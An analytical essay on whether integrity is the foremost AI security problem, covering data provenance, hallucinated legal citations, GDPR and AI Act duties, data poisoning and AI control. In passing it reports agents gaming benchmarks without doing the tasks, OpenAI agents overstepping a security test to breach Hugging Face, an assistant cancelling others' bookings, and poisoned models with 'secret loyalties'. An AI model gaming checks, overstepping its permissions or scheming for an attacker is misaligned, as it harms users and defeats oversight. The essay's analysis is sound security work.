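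The fullest version of the case is Inrupt's *Gen AI will fail until we hold it accountable for data integrity* (2023), which has no named author. Inrupt argues that people with direct access to their data will have the means and the motive to clean and organise it, but offers no evidence that they do. A patient would probably correct a wrong allergy in their medical record. Far fewer people would tidy ten years of old addresses, and a loan applicant has good reason to delete the record of a missed payment. If the bank signed the payment record, the applicant could withhold it but not alter it, and it would be as accurate as the bank's own bookkeeping.

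Pods are also a poor source of training text for large models. The largest models in the poisoning experiment, which are small by current standards, were each trained on about 260 billion tokens. If every pod owner contributed 100,000 tokens, roughly a novel's worth, a developer would need 2.6 million owners to match that. Their calendars, messages and bank records would not replace encyclopaedias, news and computer code.

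Solid makes more sense as a place where an assistant looks up facts about its user, and Inrupt now sells it mainly for this purpose. Inrupt's *Why Consumer AI Needs a Data Integrity Foundation* (2026) describes Schneier's proposal for a personal data store separate from the AI system. The data would be provably accurate and protected against unauthorised reading and changes.

There is little public evidence that Solid is widely used. One of Schneier's readers wrote that it dates from 2016 and was "popularized never". In its 2026 pitch, Inrupt offers businesses a 60-day free trial but lists no customers or user numbers. It would probably have included the numbers if they were impressive.

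According to the same pitch, "liability is reduced massively for enterprises" when customers control their own data. This is in tension with Ottenheimer's view that the companies that build AI systems should clean up after them.

### The sanctioned lawyer

In flyingpenguin's *ChatGPT is Fraud, Court Finds Quickly and Sanctions Lawyer*, Ottenheimer argues that journalists write about privacy breaches constantly because disclosure laws, which began in 2003, forced companies to reveal them. He thinks integrity breaches may do more harm, yet reporters ignore them. When he wrote about ChatGPT's mixed-up histories, almost every reporter he spoke to told him, "I don't get it".

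Ottenheimer's example is a lawyer who used ChatGPT for research in an airline injury case and cited decisions that did not exist. Shin (2023) reported in *Humiliated lawyers fined $5,000 for submitting ChatGPT hallucinations in court* that the fine applied to both Steven Schwartz, who had done the research, and his colleague Peter LoDuca, who had signed the filing under penalty of perjury without reading any of the cases.

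LoDuca's signature was genuine but the cases were false, which is the same problem as with the supplement. Outside records exposed the fakes. According to Judge Castel in *Mata v. Avianca*, the airline's lawyers could not find most of the cases. One ruling had a docket number that belonged to a different case, and the clerk of the appeals court that had supposedly issued it confirmed that the ruling was not authentic.

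Ottenheimer's headline overstates the ruling. Castel did not find that ChatGPT was a fraud, and he saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool. He punished the lawyers for bad faith because they stood by the cases after others had questioned them, and he wrote that the record would have looked quite different if they had confessed early. The ruling makes the lawyer responsible for checking, while Ottenheimer wants to make OpenAI responsible.

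Willison linked to a *New York Times* story about the case weeks before the fine, in *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused*. That July, Dissent (2023) shared a *Washington Post* report that the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI over risks to people's reputations as well as their data, in *FTC investigates OpenAI over data leak and ChatGPT's inaccuracy*.

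Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of such court decisions. According to Vaquill AI's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026), the number of American decisions in the database that involve a lawyer rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 by October 2026. Courts are unusually good at finding this kind of error because the opposing side has a reason to check every filing. A false medical summary or a bad hiring score may have no reader with a similar reason to check it.

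### What the law requires

European law already covers part of what Ottenheimer wants. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a breach includes any security incident that leads to the loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data. Organisations must report certain breaches to the authorities within 72 hours, according to *Personal data breaches* from the EDPB, the board of European data protection regulators. Regulators' guidance calls an unauthorised or accidental alteration an "integrity breach".

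If an intruder deletes the allergy from the hospital record, the hospital may therefore have to report the deletion. A nurse's entry of the wrong drug is probably not a security incident. The GDPR's accuracy principle still requires the hospital to take reasonable steps to correct the entry, but not to announce the mistake. So in Europe, Ottenheimer's complaint about disclosure is largely wrong for tampering with personal data but largely right for honest error.

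The accuracy principle is harder to apply to a chatbot that invents facts about people. The privacy group noyb filed a complaint against OpenAI over this in 2024. Noyb's lawyer argued that a system that cannot produce accurate results must not generate data about individuals, whatever its technical limits (Fortune, 2024). *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (Binns and Edwards, 2024) examines defamation law as another possible remedy.

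The EU's AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk, such as many hiring tools. *Article 10* requires developers to manage how they collect training data and where it comes from. *Article 15* covers accuracy, feedback loops and, where appropriate, defences against data poisoning. Together they come close to broad integrity, but neither applies yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, amendments postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. One reason was that the technical standards were late.

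The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, generally within 15 days of learning of them, as Blue Note Logic's *Article 73* sets out. The duty starts on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, though it may have little practical effect until the other high-risk rules apply. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* describes a similar duty for providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks.

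Providers must report an incident only if it causes harm, such as serious damage to property or a violation of fundamental rights, so bad data alone is not enough. When a high-risk medical tool drops an allergy from a patient's summary, the provider must report it if the patient is seriously hurt, but not if a doctor notices the omission in time.

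## Does integrity matter more than other AI security problems?

Regulators deciding which AI failures companies must report, and security chiefs dividing a budget, need to know which failures matter most. Ottenheimer's answer has changed. In 2025 he put integrity first, but a flyingpenguin slide from his 2023 RSA talk has the line "C.I.A. is about balance" beside a table with two tests each for confidentiality, integrity and availability.

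The confidentiality tests are negative guidance (learning a secret from what a system rules out) and membership inference (working out whether a person's record was in the training data). The availability tests are resource exhaustion and prediction inversion. Ottenheimer's examples of exhaustion include a navigation algorithm that sent 15,000 cars through a New Jersey town with 18 police officers, and devices that mistook ordinary activity for accidents and made 185 emergency calls in ten days. For prediction inversion, he asked an image generator for things defined by an absence, such as a gap in a fence. The integrity tests are prompt injection and input manipulation.

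The two positions can be reconciled, because balancing the three aims need not mean giving them equal weight. In the *Communications* essay on Schneier on Security, Ottenheimer and Schneier write that all three are important, "but to different degrees in different contexts". They would only have to show that integrity matters most for AI agents.

But some of integrity's rise in importance also comes from reclassifying old cases. The 2023 table describes integrity as "Modifications". The *Spectrum* essay lists four kinds of integrity, and under its categories, a watch that mistakes a spin class for an accident and an image generator that draws an unbroken fence both count as failures of processing integrity.

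### Whether agents change the order

Ottenheimer and Schneier now rank integrity first mainly because agents act with less human oversight and their errors spread to other systems. Both things are true, but they also make other failures worse. An agent that nobody watches can leak a mailbox unnoticed, and an outage spreads quickly when many agents depend on one service. Leaks are also hard to reverse. A hospital can restore a corrupted record from a backup but has no similar way to undo the disclosure of a diagnosis.

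The argument is stronger when it compares integrity with availability. When a system goes down, it stops acting and somebody usually notices, but a system with false data keeps acting.

The *Spectrum* essay makes a subtler argument for ranking integrity above confidentiality. Authentication relies on correct identity records and keys, so an attacker who corrupts them can pass off a malicious agent as a trusted one. Secrecy therefore depends on integrity, since an access list protects nothing if an intruder can add a name to it. But integrity also depends on secrecy, which weakens the case for this ranking. For example, a digital signature can't be trusted once somebody steals the private key.

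In *The Age of Integrity*, Schneier writes that most attacks against AI systems are integrity attacks, and gives prompt injection and stickers that make driving systems misread road signs as examples. Someone could check this claim by counting attacks, but he offers no count. In the abstract for *Integrity in a World of AI*, a January 2026 talk at the University of Waterloo, Schneier (2026) again called integrity the most important of the three aims, and also the most elusive.

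### Support from other specialists

Gary McGraw, a software security specialist at the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, reached a similar view five years before the *Spectrum* essay. In *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (2020), McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues identified 78 risks in a generic machine learning system and went "out on a limb" to call data the most important thing to consider when securing one. In *Security Engineering for Machine Learning* (2021), McGraw counted 28 of those risks in raw data, data assembly and the finished datasets, and 11 in the learning algorithm, which he considered less of a security risk than the data.

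However, data can also lose its confidentiality. McGraw and colleagues ranked the risks within each component, and they put confidentiality first for raw data because a model trained on private records retains some of their content. Their top ten risks for the whole system begin with adversarial examples, which are inputs with small malicious changes that cause a wrong answer, followed by data poisoning. Data confidentiality is fifth, one place above data trustworthiness, which covers provenance and integrity. Still, only one of the ten risks is mainly about secrecy and none is about uptime, so the list mostly supports Ottenheimer's argument.

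McGraw's Berryville Institute of Machine Learning still gives similar advice. Its *No Security Meter for AI* (2026) recommends good assurance processes and cleaning up "WHAT piles", meaning training data. An article in Lawfare explains that people turn to machine learning when they cannot describe how to do a task but have many examples of what the result should be.

The institute also argues that benchmarks cannot measure AI security. It cites research showing that AI agents can exploit eight prominent benchmarks to get near-perfect scores without completing a single task. Any confident ranking of security problems, including Ottenheimer's, is therefore harder to defend, because nobody can reliably measure how much safer a system becomes when its owner fixes one kind of problem.

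*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) defines integrity more narrowly than Ottenheimer does, as freedom from secret or unauthorised modifications that could compromise an AI system's outputs or behaviour. Banerjee and Aarne want to protect the training data, the computers that train and run the model, and the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). Under their definition, a nurse's typing the wrong drug and a sensor fault on a 737 MAX are not integrity breaches.

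They worry about attackers who sabotage a model, making it less capable, or subvert it, making it serve the attackers. In their opening scenario, set in 2028, Chinese intelligence operatives poison a coding agent so that it adds subtle weaknesses to American software, and the developer doesn't find out for nine months. They consider "secret loyalties" the most serious long-term threat. Such a model would scheme for its attacker in many situations without needing a trigger.

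Their remedies overlap with Ottenheimer's on tamper-proof logs and records of where training data came from. But they also want auditors to test the finished model and inspect its weights for signs of tampering. They also propose AI control, in which the operator assumes the model may already be compromised, monitors it in use and blocks harmful actions. They have good reason not to rely on checking data, because in an experiment they cite, called Phantom Transfer, a language model given the exact details of a poisoning attack still failed to filter out the poisoned examples. They also want government help, through staged attacks and new research programmes, whereas Ottenheimer and Schneier put more hope in people owning their data.

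Banerjee and Aarne argue that integrity is neglected, which is different from saying that it matters most. Companies already pay for uptime because outages cost them revenue, and the research organisation RAND has published a framework for protecting model weights from theft, but integrity has no equivalent framework. Integrity may therefore deserve the next dollar of security spending even if it isn't the largest problem. Banerjee and Aarne even expect financially motivated criminals to prefer stealing weights or running ransomware, since corrupting a model pays poorly.

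### False answers from clean data

Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model would state falsehoods even if its training data contained none. A model that produced only valid statements could also be used to tell valid statements from invalid ones, so producing valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them. They prove that a model's rate of false statements is at least roughly twice its error rate at recognising valid ones, minus some correction terms.

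Recognition is easy when facts follow a pattern, as spelling mostly does. Birthdays do not follow a pattern, so a model cannot work out one person's birthday from other people's. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong after its initial training.

Later training could teach the model to say when it doesn't know, but most tests discourage that. They give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the model has a probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average, which is never worse than saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues suggest deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence threshold stated in the question. The average score for answering is then p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is positive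 only when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points, so a model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure.

Ottenheimer and Schneier can reply that an invented birthday is a processing failure, and they did warn that training can introduce faults even when the data is clean. That reply makes hallucination an integrity problem in the broad sense, but their provenance controls would not fix it, because signing every document in the training set would leave the model just as likely to guess. A better reply is that an assistant could look up the birthday instead of recalling it, and then somebody would have to make sure the record is correct.

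### Stolen weights and agents that overstep

When a thief copies a model's weights, the original is unchanged, so every hash still matches. The thief can run the copy without the developer's monitoring, or retrain it to comply with requests it used to refuse. Banerjee and Aarne use weight theft as their example of a threat to confidentiality.

Biba's strict policy would permit the theft, because its only limit on reading is that a program may not read data below its own integrity level. An untrusted program has a low level and the weights have a high one, so the program may read the weights. It may not change them, since Biba's rules were meant only to prevent such changes.

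If the theft counts as a failure of contextual integrity because the weights have gone somewhere they should not, then almost every leak is an integrity breach, and confidentiality hardly exists as a separate aim. A more persuasive argument is that an intruder who can copy the weights may also be able to replace them. Banerjee and Aarne worry about such swaps and recommend that developers sign each saved version of a model. A swapped model could reach every user and might well do more damage than a stolen one, though the theft might be worse if the model could help someone build a weapon.

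Agents can also do harm when their data is sound and no one is attacking them. Suppose an AI office assistant needs a meeting room, sees from an accurate calendar that every room is taken, and cancels someone else's booking. In a far more serious case in July 2026, OpenAI's agents exceeded the intended limits of a security test and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as Underhill reported in *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* (2026).

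Ottenheimer has a strong reply here, because the cancelled booking is an unauthorised change to data and so breaches integrity even in the narrow sense. The *Communications* essay also recommends "granular access", meaning precise control over who can read or change what, and for which purposes. If the assistant had been allowed to cancel only its owner's bookings, the other meeting would have gone ahead. But an agent that oversteps by reading private files breaches confidentiality, and one that shuts down a server harms availability. Tight permissions would help in all three cases, so their usefulness is not a reason to rank integrity first.

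### Whether the ranking is true by definition

The sidebar to the *Spectrum* essay lists ten integrity failures, five of which involved no AI. In 1996, software on the Ariane 5 rocket converted a 64-bit number to a 16-bit format too small to hold it. The $370 million rocket veered off course and destroyed itself. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and shutting down hospitals. Ottenheimer and Schneier class both as processing failures, and Midjourney's biased pictures of chief executives as a contextual failure. Of the ten, only the SolarWinds attack clearly fits the narrow definition.

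CrowdStrike released the update itself, so nobody had tampered with it, and its customers lost service. If a logic error makes this an integrity failure, then every software bug is one too. If an improper flow of information is also enough, so are most leaks. Integrity then ranks first largely because of how Ottenheimer and Schneier have classified the cases. The ranking is not quite true by definition, since a storm that cuts the power or an attacker who floods a server with requests can stop a system without making anything in it wrong, but few other problems fall outside the category.

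The broad category would still be useful if one remedy worked for everything in it, and an independent check before the machine acts does work for some of it. A range check could have caught the Ariane number, a comparison with the second sensor could have exposed the fault on the 737 MAX, and a trial on a few computers would probably have stopped the CrowdStrike update. Such checks are good engineering advice, though engineers already call much of this testing. They don't help with Midjourney until people decide what mix of chief executives the pictures should show.

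Ottenheimer used to treat appropriate use as separate from security. Discussing his 2023 talk in *Pen Testers Need to Hack AI… Out of Existence*, he said that a secure server is not necessarily safe if someone runs it in an unacceptable way. By 2025 he and Schneier had made appropriate use part of integrity, and therefore part of security.

### What a narrower claim would have to show

If integrity means only that nobody has changed the data, the model or its instructions without authorisation, evidence could refute the claim that it is the biggest AI security problem. Researchers would need a representative set of AI incidents, a rule written in advance for sorting them into categories, and an estimate of the harm in each incident. For the claim to hold, integrity failures would have to cause more total harm than either confidentiality failures or availability failures.

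Integrity would deserve the most new money if an extra million dollars of protection prevented more harm there than in any other category. That benefit is r × n × h, where n × h is the category's total harm and r is the share of it that the money would prevent. Suppose leaks cause 100 units of harm and the money would prevent 1% of it, for a benefit of 1 unit. If tampering causes only 40 units but the money would prevent 5%, the benefit is 2 units, so tampering would be the better investment even though it is the smaller problem.

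Schneier's claim that most attacks on AI are integrity attacks is about n and leaves out how much harm each attack does. Banerjee and Aarne's argument that integrity is neglected is mainly about r, because the first protections in a neglected area are often the cheapest. Neither source gives the figures needed to compare the three aims.

Ottenheimer's recent spending advice is more conventional than his ranking. In *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, Ottenheimer (2026) disputed Anthropic's account of its Mythos model's hacking abilities and told security chiefs to fund faster patching, better detection of intruders on individual machines, and an inventory of their equipment and software. These measures protect all three aims. The advice concerns attackers who use AI, so it does not contradict his view of how to secure AI systems themselves.

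Two months later, Ottenheimer (2026) wrote in *The National Academies Launders Mythos* that the actual risk was Anthropic describing the dangers of its own models without independent science to check its claims. This resembles his argument about data, but it concerns a company's claims instead of a training set.

Counting reported incidents would not settle the ranking either. Ottenheimer has complained that disclosure laws expose privacy breaches while many integrity failures go unreported. The count would also miss any backdoor that nobody has triggered.
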